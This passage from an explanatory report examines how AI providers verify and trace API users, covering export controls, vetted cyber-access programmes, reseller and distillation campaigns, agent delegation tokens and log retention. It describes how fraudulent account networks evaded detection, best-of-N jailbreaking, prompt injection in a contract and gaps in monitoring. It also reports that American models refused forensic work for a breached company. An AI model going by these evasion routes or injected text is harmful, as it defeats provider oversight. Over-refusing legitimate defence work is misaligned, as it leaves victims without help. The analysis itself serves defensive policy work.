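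Other export controls use attributes that are easier to check. "Is informed" letters normally require a licence for dealings with specific counterparties, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and a seller can compare a customer's name with a list. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* describes a rule on remote access to advanced chips that BIS issued in November 2026. The rule applies to data centres that supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in certain countries including China. It doesn't depend on the user's nationality, so a Chinese engineer at an American company can keep working. But the data centre's operator must know who owns its customers, and BIS expects the exporters of the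 chips to keep records of how the operator checks. OpenAI's published requirements for verifying a business don't include ownership, so a model provider that faced a similar rule would have to collect more information.

### How the government narrowed the rule, then withdrew it

On 26 June Lutnick replaced part of the nationality rule with a list of approved organisations for Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

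A gateway can apply this rule because each listed organisation has an account and the gateway can match each request to an account. The Indian engineer could use Mythos 5 again if her employer was on the list. A contractor working beside her might not qualify, since the exemption covered employees, but the gateway couldn't tell them apart if they shared a key. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list at any time, so Anthropic had to be ready to remove an organisation at short notice.

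Lutnick ended the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his post on X: "The controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn." Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

The changes Anthropic announced concerned the model's safeguards and the company's dealings with the government. It had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about serious misuse. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter listed three commitments: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them or circumstances changed.

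Anthropic did not announce a nationality check, so a second order in the same terms could leave it with the same choice. BIS has not ruled out such an order. Its under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). On 3 August, five senators asked the administration in a letter whether it would again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

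### Trusted access for security work

Providers write easier rules for themselves because they can choose attributes they are able to check. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that relax a model's safeguards for security professionals they have vetted.

Individuals and organisations can both apply to OpenAI's programme. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says the company may ask organisations about their security capabilities, the defensive work they want to do and the workspace they will use. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and approval is not automatic. The process for individuals includes a government ID check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that, since 1 September 2026, individuals have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential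 tied to a physical device, or return to standard access.

Approved users get models that refuse less. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* describes one such model, which can also analyse compiled software for weaknesses when the source code isn't available. Malware analysts do this routinely, but it is just as useful to someone trying to break into a commercial product.

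Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers its Opus and Sonnet models. According to the company's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, organisations apply once and then choose which staff to include. The applicant supplies details for an identity check, describes its security work and declares that it has the security controls required for the level of access it wants. There are two levels, Defense Access and Red Team Access (a red team attacks a system with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses). Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply as individuals, but only for Defense Access.

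Some work stays blocked at either level. Cycode, a security company that joined the programme, describes two categories of blocked activity. Activities in the first, such as exploiting a vulnerability, have clear defensive uses, and Anthropic may unlock them after vetting. Anthropic never unlocks the second, which includes writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk. An email from Anthropic's safeguards team, which Fintable (2026) published, confirms that the second category stays blocked even for approved users. Approved users can appeal if a classifier wrongly blocks work that their approval covers.

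Approval reaches the gateway in steps. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that Anthropic issues a grant to the organisation, and an administrator assigns it to particular workspaces. The hospital tester could give the grant to its testing team and withhold it from its accounts department. But the administrator chooses who joins the workspace, so when Anthropic approves a company, it is in practice approving whoever the company lets in.

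Both programmes are for cybersecurity. Vetting biologists in the same way would mean checking different attributes, such as their laboratory and its safety approvals. It would probably also be harder. A security tester can often produce a contract in which the network's owner agrees to the test, which is strong evidence of legitimate purpose. A biologist studying how a virus spreads can't show consent from the people a leak would harm, so the provider would have to rely more on the institution's reputation.

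### What approval cannot predict

Even a vetted applicant's description of its work is mostly a promise. OpenAI says in the Japanese version of its application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. An employee of a respected security company might sell what the model finds, and no one could have predicted it from the company's application.

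The companies therefore attach conditions that apply after approval. OpenAI requires approved organisations to cover its costs, without a cap, if a third party brings a claim over misuse of the organisation's credentials. That gives a solvent company a strong reason to supervise its staff, but would hardly deter a criminal applying through a shell company. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. It once excluded organisations whose agreements with it barred data retention, but most can now join by setting up a separate workspace with retention turned on.

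The checks also turn away people who may be legitimate. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a forum user who described himself as a security researcher at a large company reported that he had passed OpenAI's identity check but still could not join the program as an individual. OpenAI told him that either it couldn't verify his identity or his account was ineligible. He suspected a bug, but OpenAI may instead have identified him correctly and rejected him on other grounds. An honest applicant who isn't told which reason applies will find it hard to know what to correct.

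Refusing to help a defender during an attack can do real damage. The Office of Senator Gillibrand letter describes a company whose network OpenAI's models broke into during an internal test in July. According to the senators, the company had to use a Chinese model to investigate the breach because American models refused too much of the forensic work. Vetting could have solved this if the company had applied beforehand, but a victim that first applies during a break-in has to wait for a decision while the intruder is still in its network.

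## When the account holder is not the real user

Even if the software firm has genuine papers, an honest director and a real business summarising contracts, and passes every check the provider makes, the provider may not know who is using the firm's key.

The account holder and the real user can differ for ordinary reasons as well as criminal ones. The firm might sell its contract tool to 300 law offices, whose lawyers use the model through the firm's account. A reseller might buy access in bulk and sell it to strangers. A thief might copy the firm's key, or an employee might lend it to a friend. The firm might also run an agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, and leave it running overnight for a lawyer who has gone home.

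In each case the usage record identifies only the account. The provider may find other clues in the request's content or IP address, but it has to get the real user's name from somebody else.

| Situation | What reaches the gateway | Who could name the real user |
|---|---|---|
| A business serves its clients through one account | Requests of a similar kind, on behalf of many people | The business, if its clients log in |
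| A reseller sells access on | Unrelated work mixed together, in one account or spread over thousands | The reseller, if it asked |
| Somebody uses a stolen or borrowed key | The customer's usual traffic, plus requests that may differ in subject, hour or address | The lender of a borrowed key; perhaps only the thief if the key is stolen |
| An agent works for somebody | Bursts of requests, often outside office hours | The business, if it recorded who started the agent |

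A provider can ask the software firm about its law offices and expect an answer. A thief won't answer, and may go on using a stolen key for some time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that lasted about three weeks. Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole companies' AI keys from those companies' software suppliers. They used one of the keys to break into a French retail chain and probe another company's identity platform. Tracing that break-in through the usage records would have led to the key's owner, another of the gang's victims. Because the key was stolen from a supplier, the owner might not have prevented the theft even by guarding its own computers well.

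### The distillation campaigns

Resellers can hide users on a much larger scale. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and of using the answers to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

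Anthropic does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It says the three companies got around this by using proxy services, which resell access from large networks of fraudulent accounts. The networks spread their requests across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that also sell Claude, and they replace any account Anthropic bans. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

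Many people use such services for simpler reasons, such as price. Okta, which sells login software, found sellers offering 70 to 90% off subscription prices, often for payment in cryptocurrency. One seller pooled accounts that came with free cloud credits and charged clients 5 to 15% of the official price per token. Its own status page showed 881 users. The provider would have attributed their requests to whoever appeared to hold the pooled accounts.

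Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence, using internet addresses, request metadata (technical details that accompany a prompt), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners who had seen the same actors. It traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and the timing fitted MiniMax's published product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

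These claims are specific, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check how it traced a request to a named researcher. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because the accused companies compete with it and it cites the campaigns as support for chip export controls it already favoured. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named the same companies, together with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). This adds some weight to Anthropic's claims, although the agencies may have relied partly on information from the American AI companies.

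None of the three companies had replied publicly or to media requests when TechInformed covered the accusation in February. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of rapidly switching between access methods to avoid detection. *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'* (Gokce, 2026) reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson answered that the country's progress in AI came from its own efforts. In September, the Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and said that American companies distil Chinese models too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In its statement, the ministry defended distillation as a technique but didn't address the fraudulent accounts.

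The evidence that account holders are often not the real users is stronger than the evidence against any particular company. Okta found the pooled accounts by reading the sellers' advertisements, so its finding doesn't depend on Anthropic's attribution.

### Counting requests across accounts

The 16 million exchanges were spread across 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the campaigns ran for weeks to months. Over 30 days, 670 exchanges would be about 22 a day, which is normal for a programmer.

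The number of exchanges per account varied widely. If Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, as Anthropic says, those accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, roughly five times the overall average.

In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of using about 25,000 accounts. Lawfare gives a slightly higher number, and eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* gives a slightly lower one. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports the counts Anthropic published in September. The averages below are calculated from those numbers.

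| Activity alleged by Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 over weeks to months |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | About 1,150, or 26 a day |
| Moonshot, ten days | About 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56, or 6 a day |
| Z.ai, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 2,800, or 280 a day |
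| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 that day |

Suppose a provider flags every account that sends more than 1,000 requests a day. None of these averages would reach the limit, although some individual accounts may have exceeded it. If the provider could link just 200 of the 25,000 accounts in the second row, their combined total would be more than 5,000 requests a day, and it could flag the group. An honest company may send just as many, but it has little reason to spread them over 200 accounts that it presents as unrelated.

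To link accounts, the provider needs something they have in common. Anthropic says the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns with coordinated timing. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Alibaba's accounts used the same fixed prompt, which allowed Anthropic to attribute their activity to a single operation.

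Unrelated accounts can also match by chance, and the number of chance matches grows quickly because the provider compares accounts in pairs. With *n* accounts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or about 5 billion for 100,000 accounts. If one unrelated pair in 10,000 shares some feature, such as an office network, the provider gets about 500,000 false links. If it also requires a match on a second feature that is independent and equally rare, about 50 remain. Real features are seldom independent. Colleagues may share both a network and a company card, for example, so the true number would be between 50 and 500,000.

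A wrongly linked customer may lose the account or, if the provider follows the US agencies' advice, get worse answers. The agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training material. An honest customer might not notice the change and so have no reason to appeal.

A reseller can stay below any one provider's threshold by spreading its requests over several. The agencies therefore recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators (services that offer many companies' models through one connection) compare activity. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. But sharing requires companies to give competitors information about their customers, and one company's mistake can shut somebody out of every frontier model at once.

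Companies that receive a shared warning are also not obliged to act on it. Okta told Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, about two addresses that the pooled-account seller used. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of one and, as of 16 July 2026, had declined to act on the other.

### What a reseller's clients receive

A reseller also controls which model answers its clients. The fingerprint checks on shadow APIs mentioned earlier come from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

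Zhang and colleagues started with papers accepted at two large AI conferences in 2024. Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. They then searched the code-hosting site GitHub for other projects that contained the same web addresses, added any new services those projects used, and repeated the search until it found no more. They found 17 services, used in 187 research papers. They counted a service only if it sold access under its own credentials and didn't disclose how it reached the model, which excluded documented cloud channels such as Microsoft's Azure.

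Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Only one had a valid company registration, and four had closed by the time the study was written up.

For closer tests, Zhang and colleagues chose three popular, easy-to-reach services that offered a broad range of models. They tested eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints (the addresses at which a service offers each model). They sent prepared questions to every endpoint. At 11 of the 24, the answers most resembled those of a model other than the one advertised. For example, two services that claimed to offer GPT-5 gave answers closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-source model.

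The researchers also ran this method on endpoints whose real models they knew. It wrongly flagged 3% of the cases with no substitution and missed 5% of the substitutions, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the 11 failures. But a failure doesn't always mean the client got a cheaper model. At one service, the endpoint for GPT-5 mini looked like the larger GPT-5.

A passed check did not guarantee quality either. All three services appeared to supply the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it scored about 37% on medical exam questions through them, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had cut the model's reasoning to save money. They also found that higher prices did not predict better performance. They say this refutes the idea that paying more buys better service, but 24 endpoints are too few to settle the question.

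Zhang and colleagues limit their findings on performance and model identity to the three services they tested. Only their findings on how researchers use shadow APIs and how little the sellers disclose cover all 17 services. They add that a mismatch between the advertised model and the fingerprint doesn't establish what the seller intended.

The substitutions complicate an investigation. If a small open-source model answered a client's request, the client may sincerely say that they used GPT-5, but OpenAI would have no record of it. Moonshot allegedly caused the opposite mismatch, in which people used Claude without knowing it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from customers of its own model, Kimi, to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. These are the roughly 300,000 exchanges in ten days listed above. Infobae reports that DeepSeek used a similar method, and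 Exame reports that some of the exchanges contained sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and people with links to governments.

### Making customers answer for their own clients

Banks have a similar problem when they serve other banks. A small foreign bank may keep an account at a large bank in New York and use it to send its own customers' payments. The large bank, known as the correspondent, has the small bank's name on the account but has never dealt with the people whose money it moves.

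The Financial Action Task Force requires the correspondent bank to learn what the small bank does, assess its controls against money laundering and get approval from its own senior management, but does not expect it to identify all of the small bank's customers. If those customers can use the account directly, the correspondent must also satisfy itself that the small bank has checked them and can supply their details on request. US law also bans accounts for foreign shell banks, which have no physical presence in any country. It also requires the correspondent to find out whether certain higher-risk foreign banks pass on payments for other banks.

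A model provider could put similar duties into its contracts. The software firm would have to identify its 300 law offices, keep their details up to date and give those details to the provider if it found misuse. This would be little extra work for the firm, since it already sends them invoices. It would be much harder for a company with a free app and a million users, many of whom would leave if asked for a passport. The provider could reduce the burden by applying the duty only to customers who pass on access to its most dangerous models.

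Enforcement would be harder than in banking. A government supervisor normally inspects the small bank, and the correspondent bank can take that into account. No such supervisor inspects the software firm's client checks, so the model provider must inspect them itself, pay an auditor or take the firm's word. When checks like these cost more than an account earned, some large banks closed the accounts of small banks in poorer countries, and model providers might drop small resellers for the same reason.

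Contracts have little effect on resellers who hide from the provider. Zhang and colleagues note that official terms already prohibit reselling API keys, and the shadow services do it anyway. A provider can't enforce a reseller's duty to check its clients if it can't identify the reseller. Such duties therefore best suit honest businesses with many clients, where the main problem is that the provider doesn't know who those clients are.

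For those businesses, an end-user identifier would give the provider more detail with little extra work. The customer assigns each of its users a code and sends it with each request. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered an optional field for this. If someone at one law office starts asking for malicious software, the provider can block that user's code without blocking the other 299 offices. The code needn't contain a name, so the lawyers keep some privacy, but an investigator must then ask the software firm who the user is.

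The provider can't tell whether customers assign the codes honestly. A careless customer might send the same code for everyone, and a dishonest reseller could make codes up. Requiring the field would therefore most improve the provider's records on cooperative customers. It would also create a modest privacy risk, since a code that stays the same for years lets the provider build a history of one person's requests.

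### Credentials that are harder to copy

Since a copied API key works as well as the original, Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with short-lived access tokens. The customer's program sends an ID and a secret to a login server, which returns a token. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but a thief who takes the secret can keep requesting new ones.

A token can also be tied to a particular machine. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes tokens that work only with a private key, a secret number that the machine uses to sign messages and never sends. The machine signs details of each request, such as the address it is calling and the time. The gateway checks the signature, so a stolen token is useless without the private key. If the key is kept in a hardware chip that doesn't release it, an intruder can't copy the key to another machine.

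Tokens like these might have limited the three-week theft, depending on how the supplier stored the stolen key. They take more work to run than a key pasted into a settings file, because customers must set up each server, replace keys when hardware fails and provide for cloud machines that exist for only a few minutes. An intruder who controls the customer's machine can still have it sign requests for as long as the intrusion lasts.

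Binding a token to a machine does little against resellers, who don't need to hand out their credentials. Okta examined a pooled-account service that gave each client a key to the service's gateway and forwarded the requests through accounts the service controlled. Even with binding, the provider would have received a valid signature from the reseller's machine.

Okta also proposes requiring a passkey to open an account, since credentials tied to hardware are hard to produce in bulk. Okta has seen no passkeys in the sign-up fraud it tracks. This is encouraging, but Okta sells passkey support, and fraudsters may not have needed passkeys while most services accepted weaker credentials. Okta itself says that a passkey won't stop a determined person from opening an account.

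### Agents that act for somebody

According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat an agent as a separate identity. If the software firm's agents all use one key, the firm itself may not know which agent sent a request.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a delegation token that a person issues to an AI agent. A service that receives the token can check that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person and that this person has allowed the action. The token identifies the agent, contains information about the person, lists what the agent may do and carries a cryptographic signature to guard against forgery. It builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many existing logins, so services would not have to build support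 for it from scratch.

Otsuka and colleagues describe how a login system can issue a token of this kind. The agent presents its own credential and a token from the person it works for. The login server checks both and issues a new token that names the person and the agent separately. When the lawyer leaves an agent to summarise 200 contracts overnight, the gateway could record both the lawyer and the agent. If the token allowed only work on contracts, the gateway could also refuse a request to search a website for security flaws.

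The token identifies the person only as well as the login behind it does. South and colleagues allow a link to just an email account, which might reveal no more about the lawyer than a throwaway mailbox. The firm could instead use its staff login, but it would have to decide how much of each employee's identity to share with the provider. It could also ask the lawyer to approve each important step on a phone. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that these approvals can keep up with agents, which may take many steps while the lawyer is asleep.

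A valid token also doesn't mean the agent is doing what the lawyer wanted. One of the contracts might contain text that tricks the agent into doing a different task. If the new task falls within the permissions, the gateway will accept it and record the lawyer as the person responsible. Narrow permissions reduce the damage, but they also make the agent stop more often to ask for help.

Delegation becomes harder to trace when agents use other agents. The lawyer's agent might send a contract to a translation company's agent, which calls a model through a third company. Each should receive no more authority than the one before it, a principle called scope attenuation. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service verify the whole chain back to a person. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions, so software can't reliably tell whether "edit documents"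 at one company allows more than "process text" at another. The gateway at the end may be able to verify only the company that called it. To find the lawyer, an investigator would then have to ask each company in turn whom it was working for.

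## What a usage record contains and who receives it

An investigator tracing the lawyer's request would start with the gateway's usage record. The record shows which account made the request and how much it used, but it doesn't include the contract or the summary. Providers store that text separately, often for only 30 days, and some customers arrange for them not to store it at all.

### The record, field by field

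A detailed record for the contract summary might look like this. Most of the fields appear in OpenAI's or Anthropic's documentation, and the values are illustrative.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:12 UTC | When the request arrived |
| Account | The software firm | Who holds the contract with the provider |
| Workspace or project | Contract tool | The part of the firm that used the model |
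| Key | The key's ID | Which credential the server presented, without the secret itself |
| User or service account | The firm's server | Which login inside the firm made the request |
| Model | Claude Opus 5.5 | Which model answered |
| Region | Global | Where the model may run |
| Uncached input tokens | 11,800 | The contract |
| Cached input tokens | 1,200 | The firm's standing instructions, which the provider had already processed |
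| Output tokens | 3,100 | The summary and the model's reasoning |
| Reasoning tokens | 2,400 | The working that the model wrote before its answer |
| Outcome | Completed | Whether the request succeeded |

The region is easy to misread because, in a sample record from Anthropic, it describes where the model runs, not where the user is. It would not have helped the company find foreign users in June. The user field can also mislead, because here it identifies a server and not the lawyer.

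Neither company gives customers exactly this record. OpenAI's *Usage* lists tokens by key, project, user and model, but its figures for text models don't include a region or a count of reasoning tokens. OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* says the reasoning count can come with the answer itself, which helps explain why a short answer may use many tokens.

The usage reports also combine requests. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* offers totals per minute, hour or day, so if 40 lawyers use the contract tool in the same minute, the firm gets one set of numbers for all of them. OpenAI warns that when several applications share a key, customers can't tell from the total which one made a request. It advises them to compare the total with their own logs.

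A customer's own logs can have gaps. A program may receive an answer piece by piece, with the token counts in the last piece. If the connection breaks before that piece arrives, the customer may never get the counts, even though the model has already run.

### Questions that need the text

Everything in the table above is metadata, which is enough for some questions an investigator might ask about the software firm.

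| Question | Is the usage record enough? | What else the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the firm use a restricted model in October? | Yes | |
| Had the provider verified the firm by then? | No | The provider's verification file |
| Did use jump after a key leaked? | Yes | Other evidence, to rule out an innocent cause |
| Did somebody ask for a summary or for ransomware? | No | The prompt |
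| Did the model help or refuse? | Usually not | The answer, since a refusal may also count as a completed request |
| Which lawyer asked? | No | The firm's own log |

A regulator checking whether a provider sold a restricted model only to verified customers would therefore need the usage records and the verification files, linked by a common account number, but not the prompts. Someone investigating misuse usually does need the text.

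Some misuse is hard to recognise even from the text of a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of getting through, 300 of them have a 95% chance of at least one success. In the metadata, the attack would appear as 300 requests of similar length, but a law office's work on 300 standard leases might look the same. A safety system could distinguish the two by comparing the prompts, but only if the provider had kept the prompts.

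Providers also produce classifier scores for requests, which fall between metadata and text. OpenAI includes these scores in its abuse-monitoring logs with prompts and answers, and treats usage statistics and billing information as a separate category. When a classifier flags a violation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* allows the text to be kept for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. An investigator in the fifth year could therefore find a high score for dangerous content but have no text with which to check whether the classifier was right.

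### How long providers keep prompts and answers

By default, OpenAI keeps its API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to prevent harm. Some features store material for other purposes, and uploaded files can remain stored until the customer deletes them. Anthropic deletes ordinary API prompts and answers within 30 days, unless the content is flagged, the law requires Anthropic to keep it, or the customer controls the service's storage.

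Both companies also offer zero data retention, under which they process prompts and answers without storing them. OpenAI must first approve the customer, who can then apply the setting to the whole organisation or to individual projects. Two requests from the same firm on the same day may therefore leave very different evidence. Zero retention at OpenAI covers customer content but not billing information, so OpenAI may still keep the token counts.

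Anthropic made an exception for its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. For these models, text is kept for at least 30 days, whereas for ordinary API use it is kept for at most 30 days. The rule applies on every platform that sells the models. If a customer uses them through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the text stays with Amazon or Google, and an investigator may have to ask that company for it. The rule doesn't cover Google's Gemini or Amazon's own models.

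| Arrangement | Prompts and answers | What an investigator can't do later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Up to 30 days in monitoring logs, with exceptions | Read most ordinary requests after a month |
| Anthropic API, default | Deleted within 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged | Read unflagged requests after a month |
| Zero retention at either company | Not stored, with narrow exceptions | Read the text even the next day |
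| Fable and Mythos, default, including through Amazon and Google | At least 30 days, then deleted unless flagged or legally required | Read unflagged requests once the provider deletes them |
| Fable and Mythos, customer-held storage | 30 days in the customer's cloud | Read the text without the customer's help |

A month is shorter than some of the campaigns Anthropic has described, such as the 45-day one it linked to Alibaba. A provider that noticed such a campaign only on its last day would already have deleted about the first two weeks of text, except for requests it had flagged. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argues for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" without claiming that 30 days is the right number.

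Zero retention is especially damaging after a key is stolen. The thief's requests go straight to the gateway, bypassing the customer's servers, so the customer has no copy of them. If the provider kept no text either, the customer could learn from the usage record when and how much the thief used the model, but not what for.

### Monitoring without handing over the text

Customers have serious reasons to want zero retention. A bank may have to notify its clients and change its contracts if another company will hold its data. Legal privilege or rules on drug-safety reports may restrict who can read the material. Anthropic said that none of its staff could read the retained conversations by default, and that only a small group of reviewers could do so after a flag or in similarly controlled circumstances. Many customers in regulated industries still found the retention rule hard to accept.

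Anthropic had warned that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow, in a report quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. OpenAI didn't follow, and said in August that it could serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A provider can lose customers by keeping more evidence than its rivals, which makes voluntary retention hard to sustain.

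On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and it released an early version in November. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account for 30 days and holds the encryption keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, scans the stored text for signs of an attack spread over many requests. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications. Its real-time classifiers still applied, but even some use of Fable left no text to investigate.

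Anthropic's accounts of who receives the alerts differ slightly. Its September announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, says flags go directly to the customer. By November, Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, had told Metz that Anthropic would also get an alert, but no access to the related data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds that the alerts contain neither prompts nor answers. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider operates the safeguards.

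This arrangement works well when the customer is a victim, such as when a thief uses the software firm's key, because the thief's requests should end up in the firm's own storage, where its staff can read them. It works much less well when the firm misuses the model on purpose, because the firm receives a warning that the software has detected the misuse and also controls access to the evidence. Anthropic can still act on its own alert, and it decides which organisations are eligible, so the risk is smaller than it would be if anyone could join.

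OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company can use these to decide whether enforcement is necessary, and that its staff never see the flagged content unless the customer shares it. An honest customer who wants to appeal may therefore have to reveal the material it chose the system to protect.

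OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then review content that classifiers flag. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, so a guilty customer could stop before the change takes effect.

### Who receives records today

Customers can already view their own usage on dashboards and export the data, and eligible Anthropic customers can request logs of access to their retained data. These records help a customer control its costs or notice a stolen key. A regulator could ask the customer for them, but would first have to identify the customer.

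Outside authorities receive much less. The clearest example of what they do receive is apparent child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI must report by law. Even under a zero-retention contract, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible abuse for manual review. A provider can therefore combine zero retention with a narrow duty to report.

An October 2025 overview from OpenAI also lists threat intelligence reports, public reports on enforcement, and collaborations with the American and British government institutes that test AI models. Outsiders can learn about particular cases or what a model can do from these, but they aren't a source of usage records.

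OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages on usage and retention describe no routine delivery of usage records to a regulator or independent auditor. Such deliveries may still happen under confidential agreements, which these pages might not mention. Based on the public documentation, the fourth premise holds for records that reach the provider and its customers, but not for records that reach an independent authority.

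### Ways to inform an outside recipient

Heim and colleagues treat keeping records and reporting them to authorities as separate tasks. A government could require a provider to keep detailed records but ask to see very few of them. The government has roughly four options.

| Method | What the recipient learns | Cost in privacy and commercial secrecy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous copy | Each account's use of each model | High, and it falls on every customer | Seconds or minutes |
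| Periodic totals | Overall use, perhaps divided by model and verification status | Low, unless a group contains very few customers | Up to a full reporting period, plus preparation |
| Reports of suspicious cases | Details of what the provider noticed and considered serious | Falls on flagged customers, including innocent ones | Time to detect and review |
| Inspection on request | Whatever it asks for that the provider still has | Can be deep, but for few accounts | Until someone has a reason to ask |

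A continuous copy would let the recipient run its own tests and compare accounts at different providers. A government agency would find it harder to find analysts who could make sense of the data than to store it. If a provider handled a billion requests a day and each record took 500 bytes, the copy would grow by 500 gigabytes a day, which an agency could afford to store.

The loss of privacy would be serious even if the records contained no prompts. If a law office suddenly used the model all night for a client, and the client announced a takeover a week later, anyone who could see the records could have profited from the pattern. The provider would also disclose how much each customer buys, which its competitors would like to know. Ansari notes that monitoring each query affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law in this area is less developed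 than the technology.

Periodic totals avoid most of this. A provider might report that 4,000 accounts used a restricted model in October and that it had verified 3,998 of them. The regulator wouldn't learn who the other two were, but it would know to ask. With monthly reports, though, it wouldn't learn of a sale on 1 October until November at the earliest.

Reporting only suspicious cases is closest to what banks do. Most customers are not reported, but the recipient learns only about misuse that the provider detected and chose to report. A provider might file few reports because it detects misuse poorly or because very few of its customers are criminals.

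Inspection on request has precedents outside banking. Heim and colleagues mention airlines, which must keep records on passengers, and communications companies, which some governments require to keep information on customers' activities for a set period. The length of that period matters because an inspector can't examine deleted records. If a provider deletes text after 30 days, an inspector who comes once a quarter will find only about a third of the quarter's unflagged prompts.

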